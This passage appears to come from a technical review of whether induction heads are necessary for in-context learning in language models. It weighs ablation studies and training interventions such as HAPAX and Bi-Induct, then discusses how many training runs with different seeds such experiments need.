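The choice of measure cannot explain every conflicting result. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) measured few-shot accuracy and still found large effects in Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads), both bigger than any of Yin and Steinhardt's models. They replaced the outputs of the strongest induction heads with averages from ordinary English sentences. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of random heads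 from the same layers.

In one task, the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they were random. With ten demonstrations, accuracy was as follows, where guessing would give about 50%:

| | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| 1% of heads removed, random | 85.9 | 86.9 |
| 1% of heads removed, induction | 59.7 | 73.4 |
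| 3% of heads removed, random | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| 3% of heads removed, induction | 51.5 | 72.5 |

Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B eliminated most of its ability to do the task. On standard language datasets, removing heads usually reduced the benefit of demonstrations too. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing 1% of Llama's heads cut this benefit by 64% if they were induction heads and by 12% if they were chosen at random. Accuracy usually fell more with ten demonstrations than with none, which suggests that the removal did not just damage the model's general ability.

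Yin and Steinhardt respond that Crosbie and Shutova did not control for function-vector heads. But Crosbie and Shutova also used attention knockout, which leaves a head running but stops it from attending to certain tokens. They blocked attention to the tokens an induction head would normally attend to, which are those that followed something similar earlier. Accuracy fell about as far as when they removed whole heads, and in InternLM2-20B it often fell further. With the pattern blocked in 3% of its heads, that model scored 61.2% on the alternating letters.

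In the letter tasks, this result may not separate the effect of the induction pattern from that of anything else the heads do. The blocked tokens were the labels, line breaks and colons, and function-vector heads may need the labels too. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) found that candidate function-vector heads supporting the right answer in three Pythia models gave 34 to 52% of their attention to the labels in the demonstrations. Blocking attention to labels could therefore disable both the induction and function-vector mechanisms in a head that has both.

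Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. A head that copies earlier tokens can help when the answer must be one of two label words already in the prompt. It should help less when the task is to give an antonym, as in some of the tasks behind Yin and Steinhardt's scores, because the answer usually isn't in the prompt. One could test this by removing induction heads from Crosbie and Shutova's models, on their tasks, while leaving the function-vector heads intact.

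### Heads for recognizing labels and choosing between them

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. It classifies heads by the direction in which they shift the running total. Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction, and output in that direction makes the word more probable. Task-recognition heads shift the total strongly towards the label words as a group, while task-learning heads shift it towards the correct label more than towards the others.

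The main ablation results are averages over seven classification datasets, using Llama-3-8B with eight demonstrations. Removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the top task-learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but reduced the share of permitted labels by only about 10%, so the model still usually answered with a permitted label but often chose the wrong one.

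Induction heads overlapped mainly with the task-recognition heads, and removing either set had a similar effect. This would explain why induction heads matter in tasks with a fixed set of labels, but it doesn't fully fit the results with arbitrary labels. When the experimenters replaced familiar labels with tokens such as "0" and "1", removing the task-recognition heads had little effect, whereas Crosbie and Shutova saw accuracy fall by around 20% when they removed induction heads in tests with "Foo" and "Bar".

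"Recognition" is also used narrowly here, to mean only recognizing which answers are permitted, rather than identifying a task and applying existing knowledge of it. A task-learning head that helps to label a film review "positive" may be using knowledge of sentiment that the model had before it read the prompt. The ablations separate identifying the permitted answers from choosing among them, which is not quite the same as separating existing knowledge from learning.

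There may be further kinds of head. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies additions whose answers are all one too high, and reports a set of heads that supply the extra 1, none of which are function-vector heads. Showing that one of two known groups of heads matters more than the other does not show that the two together account for the behaviour.

### Parts that compensate or cancel out

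A head may be important even if ablating it has only a small effect, because another head may be able to do the same job. The same problem arises with redundant features of a corpus.

Yin and Steinhardt removed up to a fifth of all heads at once, which limits how much induction heads can compensate for each other. Function-vector heads could still compensate for them, because the exclusion deliberately leaves the strongest function-vector heads in place. Testing this would require removing each group separately and then both together. If the groups compensate for each other, removing both will lower accuracy by more than the sum of the separate drops, unless accuracy has already fallen to chance.

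Parts can also work against each other. Wang gave Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as whether their sum exceeds 7. Some candidate function-vector heads ("writers") supported the correct label, and others ("cancellers") suppressed it. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one family of rules, removing the writers reduced the correct label's advantage in log-probability by 0.25 nats, and removing the cancellers increased it by 0.29. Removing both had almost no effect, so a researcher who tested them only as a single group would have concluded that the heads were irrelevant.

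Removing the cancellers raised the model's accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Part of this gain may come from a change in bias toward one label, because always giving the more common label would also score about 61% if Wang's numbers and rules were all equally likely. Removing the same group made the model much worse at antonyms, so the cancellers are not harmful on every task.

Disabling one part of a model can also impair another. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling a single head in an earlier layer made a later induction head much worse at attending to the right tokens. The effect of removing the first head therefore includes the damage to the second, so adding up the effects of separate ablations can count the same contribution twice. In the smallest Pythia model, copying depended on more than attention. *Reading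 Without a Reader* (2026) reports that zeroing the model's strongest induction head changed a copying score by 1.41, while zeroing the MLP in the same layer changed it by 2.16.

### Damage that has nothing to do with the task

A large effect can also be misleading. Olsson and colleagues warn that removing a head may shift the input to an MLP so far that its neurons stop working properly, even if the head had no meaningful role. Some models seem fragile in this way. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating induction heads easily breaks Llama-3.1-8B.

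The choice of replacement can even reverse an ablation's effect on accuracy. In Wang's second family of rules, the label depended on whether the sum of two numbers was divisible by a hidden number. In the 1-billion-parameter model, replacing the writers' output with zeros lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 31.2%, while replacing it with its average raised accuracy to 63.4%, though both replacements reduced the right label's average advantage in log-probability. Bias may again be part of the reason, since about 71% of the queries would have the same label if all numbers and divisors were equally likely. An ablation that pushes the model towards the more common label can raise accuracy without making the model better at applying the rule.

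Removing random heads is the usual control for general damage. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for instance, compares the most induction-like heads in each layer with an equal number of random heads from the same layer. But removing the same number of heads may not disturb the model equally. If induction heads have larger outputs than most others, removing them changes the running total more. A better control would use heads from the same layers whose outputs vary by a similar amount. Researchers can also test the damaged model on a task that should not need the removed heads, as Crosbie and Shutova did by checking accuracy without demonstrations.

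### Scores that rise when a model gets worse

In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, ablating most of the heads that were not induction heads increased the token-loss difference, but the models had not become better at using context. Some tokens can be predicted from either general knowledge of the language or earlier text, so when an ablation damages the general knowledge, earlier text reduces the loss by more. For example, if the loss rises from 2.9 to 3.2 at token 50 but only from 2.5 to 2.6 at token 500, the token-loss difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6 even though both predictions are worse.

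Few-shot gains have the same weakness. If an ablation lowers accuracy from 70% to 55% without demonstrations and from 80% to 75% with them, the benefit of demonstrations doubles from 10 to 20 points even though the model has become worse at the task. Conversely, on one dataset in Crosbie and Shutova's tests of InternLM2-20B, removing random heads seemed to reduce the benefit of demonstrations more than removing induction heads did, partly because removing random heads had raised the score without demonstrations.

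### What a finished model cannot show about its training

Even a perfect ablation shows only how the model works now, so it cannot test Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction heads are precursors to function-vector heads. The conjecture also fits the observations that few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did, and that no head changed from carrying function vectors to doing induction.

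Yin and Steinhardt also consider another explanation for this history. The heads that seem to change from induction to function vectors may be doing both induction and something else, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does a lot of damage. But they ran that ablation on finished models too. The training method behind HAPAX instead suppresses induction while a model is still learning.

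## Changing training to test whether induction heads are needed

Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture is a stage claim, so researchers have to change training to test it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the workings of neural networks, still lists among the evidence for induction heads that they appear abruptly just as in-context learning improves sharply. But something else could cause both changes, so observing a normal training run is not enough. Researchers can also disable a head at every saved checkpoint to measure how much the model uses it at each point. This does not affect what the model learns later, because training continues from the intact version.

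### Holding part of a network fixed while the rest learns

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened in the training of a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, then one of the two again without its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could find the right label only in the context. In a method they call clamping, the researchers overwrote some of the network's activations with chosen values at every training step and let the rest of the network learn with those values in place.

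In normal training, all eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Disabling any one of them afterwards lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point. Singh and colleagues then trained the network again from the same initial weights with only one second-layer head switched on, and repeated this for each of the eight. Every version learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full network. The extra heads therefore sped up learning but were not necessary for it.

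Clamping also helped to explain why induction heads appear suddenly. An induction head depends on three abilities: copying information from each token to the next, matching the current token to that information, and copying the right label to the output. Singh and colleagues compare this to learning three quantities a, b and c when only their product affects the loss. The gradient for a is proportional to bc, so if b and c are both 0.1, a learns at a hundredth of the speed it would have if both were 1. All three therefore change slowly at first, and each speeds up the others as it grows. When the researchers supplied the other abilities through clamping, the network learned either matching or label copying without the long plateau and sudden drop in loss.

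Checkpoints of a normal run were misleading about the same process. When the researchers supplied perfect matching at each checkpoint and measured the loss, label copying also seemed to develop suddenly. This happened because label copying could not develop in the normal run until the other two abilities had.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a still simpler network and proves that, under certain assumptions, 19 numbers describe everything that training changes in it. Three of these make up an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head formed slightly sooner than usual, so it did not need the other 16 to form.

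These experiments show what an induction head needs in order to form. The answer to every question could be copied from the context, so the experiments can't show whether a language model needs induction heads for anything besides copying.

### Taking away the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in language models with a training method called HAPAX, which they describe in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They first tried to suppress the heads directly, and their failures show how hard it is to block a mechanism that training rewards:

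- They penalized heads for attending like induction heads on strings of random tokens. The model adapted to those strings but went on copying in natural text.
- They applied the penalty to the training text instead. The usual attention pattern weakened, but the model learned to copy by attending one position away.
- They reset the weights of any head that began to act like an induction head. A model with 160 million parameters then grew about three times as many of them as usual.

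They therefore left the heads alone and removed the reward for copying. HAPAX ignores the prediction error on a token if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in the context. For a token x<sub>j</sub>, the rule is:

ignore x<sub>j</sub> if (x<sub>i−1</sub>, x<sub>i</sub>) = (x<sub>j−1</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) for some earlier position i

In "Ada Quill sang and Ada Quill", the second "Ada" counts toward the training loss because "and Ada" is a new pair, but the second "Quill" doesn't because "Ada Quill" has occurred before. The model still reads every token, but the loss is the average over only the tokens that count.

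Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on the Pile, one normally and one with HAPAX. Both read 41.7 billion tokens, of which the HAPAX rule ignored 13.2 billion, or 31.7%. As a matched control, a third model ignored the same number of tokens in each context, but chosen at random. To test copying, the researchers gave the models 25 random tokens, repeated all but the last, and checked whether the models supplied it. The results after 5,000 training steps were as follows:

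| Training | Copying accuracy | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens ignored | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Ignoring nearly a third of the tokens therefore did almost no harm by itself, and the harm depended on which tokens HAPAX ignored. However, the control ran for only about a quarter of the full 19,900 steps, so it does not show how the missing practice affects few-shot accuracy at the end of training.

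Besides removing the reward for copying, the rule penalizes it. If "Ada" appears a third time and "danced" follows, the loss on "danced" counts, and it is higher if the model predicted "Quill". HAPAX ignores every token that copying a pair would have predicted correctly, so copying is wrong on all the remaining tokens and training discourages repetition. The model's accuracy at repeating passages of natural text fell during training, and six of the ten heads that attended most like induction heads made the repeated token less probable, compared with two in the normal model. The random control does not discourage repetition in this way. A more neutral rule would ignore every token whose predecessor has occurred before, whether or not copying would be right, but it would discard much more of the text, including most words after "the".

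### Tasks whose answers the model must generate

The main outcome was five-shot accuracy on 34 tasks in which the model must generate the answer instead of picking it out of the query. The tasks include giving a country's capital, forming a past tense and translating a word. In the table, "answer excluded" means that no demonstration had the same answer as the query.

| Tasks | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
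|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary prompts, the two models did about equally well overall. But some tasks have few possible answers, so a model can sometimes be right by repeating an answer from a demonstration. One task, matching musicians to their instruments, has only four possible answers. If all four were equally common, five random demonstrations would include the right one 76% of the time (1 − (3/4)<sup>5</sup>). When the right answer was excluded from the demonstrations, the normal model's average fell by 5.5 points, so part of its score had probably come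 from copying.

However, excluding the answer favors the HAPAX model in tasks with two labels, because all five demonstrations then have the wrong label for the query. A model inclined to copy will almost always be wrong, and a model that avoids repetition has an advantage even if it has learned nothing about the task. This probably explains most of an extreme result from a second pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters. Excluding the answer lowered the normal model's accuracy at judging sentiment from 61.9% to 20.6% and raised the HAPAX model's from 28.8% to 86.7%. The HAPAX model's overall lead of 22.1% to 15.1% therefore overstates how much better it is at using demonstrations.

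The tasks on word forms and translation give the fairest comparison, because their answers seldom recur and exclusion changes almost nothing. HAPAX did better on these tasks under both conditions. It formed 78.2% of past tenses correctly, compared with 55.3% for the normal model, and 76.6% of plurals, compared with 63.9%. The normal model may have lost some points by wrongly copying earlier answers, so these results do not prove that HAPAX improves learning from the prompt. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model must become good at copying before it can learn from the prompt.

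The timing supports the same conclusion. In two further pairs of runs, until about step 3,000, both models scored below 3% with the answer excluded, then they improved together. The normal models' token-loss difference had already peaked at around step 1,600, while the HAPAX models' difference stayed near zero and later became negative. When Şahin and colleagues measured this difference only on texts in which neither token 50 nor token 500 could be copied, the normal model showed no sudden jump and the two models scored about the same. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to mainly reflect copying.

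HAPAX did sharply reduce accuracy when the query contained the answer. Accuracy at picking the first of three listed words fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, and it also fell on nearly all the other tasks of this kind.

The 34 tasks are also a weak test of task learning. Most draw on facts or word forms that a model could know from pretraining, so it may only need to recognize the task. The usual test of task learning, which uses labels such as "foo" and "bar", would put HAPAX at a disadvantage, because the right answer is always a label that the model has been trained not to repeat. It therefore remains open whether a model needs induction heads to learn a new pairing of inputs and labels.

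### The induction heads that remain

HAPAX did not eliminate induction heads. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point put more than 80% of their attention where an induction head would. In the HAPAX model only one did, and it developed gradually instead of suddenly. Information about the previous token has other uses, such as joining the pieces of a word, and heads in later layers may pick it up even when training doesn't reward copying. When Şahin and colleagues inserted this information into an untrained network, some heads immediately showed a weak induction pattern, and several of these were among the strongest induction heads at the end of normal training.

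Function-vector heads formed in the HAPAX model, and disabling them hurt few-shot accuracy. This counts against a strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, in which function-vector heads can develop only after a sudden burst of strong induction heads. A weaker version is still possible, because a few weak induction heads might be enough for function-vector heads to develop.

A stricter variant of HAPAX also ignored tokens that nearly repeated an earlier pair, such as the same words with different spacing. It reduced copying further, but few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9% with ordinary prompts and 12.8% with the answer excluded, both below the normal model. Accuracy may have fallen because the remaining copying was useful, or because the variant learned from fewer tokens. It ignored 52.5% of all tokens, many of which had nothing to do with copying, and no control model ignored as many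 at random. The variant still named capitals almost as well as the normal model (29.1% against 29.6%).

### Adding practice at copying

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, giving a model more practice at copying might improve its few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with a method called Bi-Induct, which mixes short copying exercises into natural text. In the first version, each exercise is 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. A second version repeats the tokens in reverse order, and a third mixes the two. The probability of inserting an exercise before a natural text started at 50% and fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

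The models had 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, with three seeds for each condition. Models of the same size received the same amount of computation, so the copying exercises replaced natural text. This makes it a practical comparison between training on copying exercises and training on more natural text.

At the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads and made them appear two or three layers earlier in the network. At 1 billion parameters this was reversed, and the model trained only on natural text had 12 heads with some copying behaviour, compared with 6 in the best Bi-Induct model. Backward copying hardly developed, even with exercises designed for it.

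Few-shot accuracy did not improve consistently. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct model of each size averaged within 0.3 points of the natural-text model. All averages were between 22 and 25%, and the benchmarks include tests as hard as GSM8K, so the models may have been too weak for any benefit to show. On 19 simpler tasks, such as changing capitalization or choosing an item from a list, the Bi-Induct and natural-text models scored similarly at the smaller sizes, and the natural-text model was clearly best at 1 billion parameters.

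The exercises also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Sabry and Belz measured this by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better:

| Parameters | Natural text only | Forward exercises | Backward exercises | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

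With forward exercises, the loss is 0.17 nats higher for the smallest model and 0.06 higher for the largest. The increase is about the same with backward exercises, so it probably comes from the missing natural text or the random tokens rather than from forward copying. A decline in general ability could therefore hide a benefit of better copying. To separate these effects, researchers could train another model with snippets of random tokens that never repeat.

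### Heads that are present and heads that a model relies on

Sabry and Belz distinguish between a mechanism being present and a model relying on it. An induction head is present if it shows the right behaviour on a test such as a repeated random string. The model relies on the head for a task if disabling it makes the model perform worse. An induction head can therefore be present in a model that doesn't rely on it for a given task.

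To measure reliance, they disabled the most induction-like heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads, and tested the models on the 19 simpler tasks. They describe these heads as the top 2%, but with only 12 to 24 heads per layer, this comes to one head in each. The table gives the percentage change in each model's score, first for induction heads and then for random heads:

| Training text | 0.13 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters | 1 billion parameters |
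|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward exercises | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With backward exercises | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

Disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling random heads in every condition, and at each model size it harmed the natural-text model most. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text concentrates the work in a few heads that the model relies on, while the exercises spread it over heads that can replace one another.

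The table supports the first half of this better than the second. Disabling random heads raised one score by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. With the effect of disabling random heads subtracted, the natural-text model with 0.5 billion parameters loses 10.4 points, less than the models trained with forward exercises (14.1) or both kinds of exercise (12.5). Spare heads also explain the results poorly at 1 billion parameters, where the exercises led to fewer copying heads. A direct test would disable more and more induction heads to see whether the Bi-Induct models eventually lose as much as the natural-text ones. It should also leave the function-vector heads intact, which this experiment did not control for.

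How much a model appears to rely on a head can also depend on the measure. Yang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo-2-7B through training and picked out the heads that most favoured copying in their task with invented word endings. These heads' direct contribution to the output peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and was below 0.10 by 336 billion. Yet silencing such heads had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion. A head can affect the output through later parts of the network, so a small direct contribution does not mean the model has stopped using it.

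### Controlling when induction heads form

HAPAX and Bi-Induct use simple rules to decide what counts as copying. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead chose tokens by measuring how attention heads respond to them. They used a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers and 16 heads. For each token in a large sample of the training text, they estimated each head's susceptibility, which indicates how the head would change if that token counted slightly more in training. To do this, they varied the head's weights slightly and recorded how the token's loss changed relative to the average loss. This gives each token 16 numbers, and one combination of them identifies tokens that complete a repeated sequence.

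They then trained new models in which the loss on these tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as normal, with four seeds for each weight. At a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed. At 2 and 4, they formed sooner and became stronger, and models with a weight of 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two.

This is good evidence that the reward for predicting repeated sequences controls whether and when induction heads form in a small model. The intervention was not perfectly targeted, because a weight of 0 also changed how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. Wang and Murfet did not measure few-shot accuracy, and they leave the connection between such internal changes and a model's behaviour to future work.

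The timing also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the content of the text. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of weight updates U after which induction heads begin to form, where B is the number of texts in each batch and C is the length of each text in tokens:

U = e<sup>13.26</sup> / (B<sup>0.37</sup> · C<sup>0.62</sup>)

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per batch, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch to 32 texts reduces the number of updates to about 2,200 but increases the number of tokens to 71 million. Predictions correlated with observations at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

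In Muşat and colleagues' artificial task, by contrast, longer contexts delay induction heads, and the delay grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another artificial task. Longer contexts make the right token harder to find. In natural text, however, they also add repeated pairs and give the model more tokens per update, and these effects seem to outweigh the added difficulty.

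The formula implies that two runs with different batch sizes will form induction heads at different times even on the same corpus, so a study of timing has to use the same batch size in every run. Researchers also need checkpoints from before the heads form. The first available OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens, which is probably too late.

Changing the batch size to make induction heads form sooner would be a poor test of whether forming early helps, because batch size also affects learning in other ways. With texts of 1,024 tokens, larger batches made the heads form earlier, but the final loss was lowest at 64 texts per batch and rose with batches larger than that. Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether models whose heads form earlier end up better at in-context learning.

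### Necessary for what, and sufficient for what

The evidence that induction heads are necessary is strongest for copying. HAPAX models copied badly and failed at tasks whose answers were in the query. For tasks whose answers the model must generate, HAPAX is good evidence that neither the sudden appearance of strong induction heads nor the jump in token-loss difference is necessary, at least in models of this size. It does not show that a model could do these tasks with no induction heads, since a few remained.

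Bi-Induct provides only limited evidence about whether induction heads are sufficient for in-context learning. In the smaller models, strengthening the heads did not improve few-shot accuracy. However, the models trained on natural text already had induction heads, so the experiment tested whether strengthening them helps rather than whether having them is enough. At 1 billion parameters, it did not test either question, because the exercises failed to strengthen the heads.

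Training may also normally rely on a component that it can do without. Singh and colleagues' networks learned with any one of eight heads, which shows that training can find an alternative when the usual mechanism is unavailable. The HAPAX model may have done the same. Disabling the two strongest previous-token heads in the normal model cut its few-shot accuracy to almost nothing, while the HAPAX model's accuracy declined gradually as Şahin and colleagues disabled more of them. So ordinary training could still depend on induction heads to develop function-vector heads, even though a model can develop function-vector heads without many induction heads.

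## How many runs are needed and whether results hold at larger scale

The main HAPAX evidence comes from one normal run and one HAPAX run at each of two model sizes. At the smaller size, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports statistically significant differences on 22 of the 34 tasks with ordinary prompts, but its significance test treats every test question as a separate observation. HAPAX changes the training of a whole model, so a claim about the method has only one observation per condition.

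### Test questions and training runs

The study used McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, and the first alone is right on 90 and the second alone on 60. The test statistic is (|90 − 60| − 1)² / (90 + 60) = 5.6. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% significance threshold, so the 3-point gap is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. It might still come from the choice of training seed. Asking 10,000 questions would not rule that out, because there would still be only one training run per condition.

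Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes comparing two trained models from comparing two ways of training them. To compare training methods, researchers have to run each one several times, because results vary with the training data and with internal randomness such as the initial weights. Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for methods that take too much computation to run more than once, but only if this variation is small, which researchers can't check with a single run.

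*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* describes its few-shot scores as averages over seeds for the demonstrations. These seeds don't affect training, so the averages don't show how much the scores would change with another training run.

Researchers who vary prompts to support a claim about one finished model should count each prompt as a replicate, but those who vary the corpus or the training method should count each training run. Replicate runs are still uncommon in pretraining studies. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two recent comparisons of training methods, with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, that used a single run per method.

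### Calculating the number of runs

A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each condition:

runs per condition ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation across runs that differ only in their seeds, and δ is the size of the effect the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The factor of 2 accounts for the variation between runs in both conditions.

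Suppose that σ is 2 points of accuracy, which is realistic for a noisy outcome. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found standard deviations of up to 2 points for some corpora at 1 billion parameters. Detecting a 3-point effect then takes 15.68 × (2/3)² ≈ 7 runs per condition, and detecting a 1-point effect takes 63, nine times as many.

Each of the smaller HAPAX runs took about 576 GPU-hours, so 7 runs in each of two conditions would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, and 63 in each about 73,000.

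The formula assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed, vary equally in both conditions, and have a known σ. With only a few runs, researchers have to estimate σ from the same data, so they need eight or nine runs instead of seven. With three runs per condition, a common choice, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 6 points or larger. Three runs would be enough to detect the 12-point gap between the runs with intact and scattered quiz sheets, but not most of the effects that researchers argue about.

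### How much results vary between seeds

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial weights. Putting their standard deviations into the formula shows how much the answer depends on the test:

| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | 95% margin of error from the questions | Runs per condition to detect 1 point |
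|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.93 | fewer than 1 |
| Natural Questions | 3,610 | 0.60 | 1.04 | 6 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 2.74 | 11 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 8.30 | 73 |

For HellaSwag, researchers would still need two or three runs to learn that the variation is so small. The margins of error are larger than the standard deviations, but they measure how far one model's score might move with a new set of questions. Much of that uncertainty cancels out when two models answer the same questions. Training can also be the larger source of variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, in a fine-tuning project, repeating the same recipe with new seeds produced about twice as much variation as the usual error bar suggested.

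Averaging scores over tasks reduces noise. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares methods of selecting training text, with three runs from scratch per condition. The average score over seven tasks had a standard deviation of at most 0.66 points, and the methods ranked in the same order with every seed.

Madaan and colleagues also recommend continuous measures, such as the probability of the right answer, because their signal-to-noise ratio is much higher. On ARC Challenge, it is 382 for probability and 46 for accuracy. But this ratio divides the whole score by its standard deviation, including the 25% a model would get by guessing. If we count only the score above 25%, the ratios are about 26 and 17, so probability is still the better measure, but by about 1.5 times rather than eight.

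Models with similar accuracy can differ in which questions they answer correctly. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the five smallest Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Accuracy was mostly consistent across the ten runs of each size, but agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A finding about which questions a model gets right therefore needs replication even if the average score is stable.

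Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and poor final accuracy. If a fifth of all runs fail this way, a study with two conditions and one run of each has a 32% chance (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) of exactly one failed run. Researchers can reasonably exclude failed runs if they set the rule in advance and report how many they excluded from each condition. Otherwise they may hide an effect of the treatment, since changing the corpus might itself make training unstable.

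### Abilities that some runs never acquire

The formula works badly when runs either acquire an ability or don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) imitated independent runs with less compute by giving the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B new random weights, then training the model further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 10% of the text, the models split into two groups. One scored near 0% on MMLU because it failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25%, the level of guessing, or more. Most models failed when questions made up 5% of the text, and none did above 20%. The two groups were still visible when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy.

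Suppose that successful runs score 70%, failed runs score 20%, and a change to the corpus raises the share of successful runs from 50% to 70%. The average score rises from 45% to 55%, but the standard deviation across runs is about 24 points, so detecting this 10-point effect takes about 90 runs per condition. A small study could badly underestimate the variation. When half of all runs succeed, three runs have a 25% chance of all succeeding or all failing, and the results will then look stable. Researchers should therefore plot every run and report the share that succeeded separately from the scores of the successful ones.

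Copying from the prompt shows this kind of variation. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, measured when each model in the PolyPythias runs learned to continue a repeated sequence. All ten runs learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared suddenly, and at different times even among runs of the same size. If researchers test two conditions at the same training step, they may catch one just before the jump and the other just after it, and mistake a small difference in timing for a large difference in ability.

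### Cheaper designs and when they fail

Using the same seeds in both conditions and analysing the difference within each pair can reduce the number of runs needed. If scores in the two conditions have correlation ρ, the number of pairs needed is the formula's number of runs per condition multiplied by (1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls from 63 runs per condition to 32.

The correlation may be much lower than this, because tiny differences early in training grow. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much final loss varied among models with 300 million parameters, using five runs per comparison. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together, so sharing initial weights may achieve little if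 the data order differs between the two conditions.

Sharing seeds between conditions seems to have made the comparison less noisy in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which tests whether a first stage of training on artificial data improves models with 3 billion parameters. On a grammar test, scores for models without that stage spanned 1.6 points across three seeds. If scores in the two conditions had varied independently and by the same amount, the differences between them should have spanned about 2.3 points, but they spanned 1.2, from −0.3 to +0.9. Three pairs are too few to be sure that sharing seeds helped, or to tell whether the first stage raises or lowers grammar scores.

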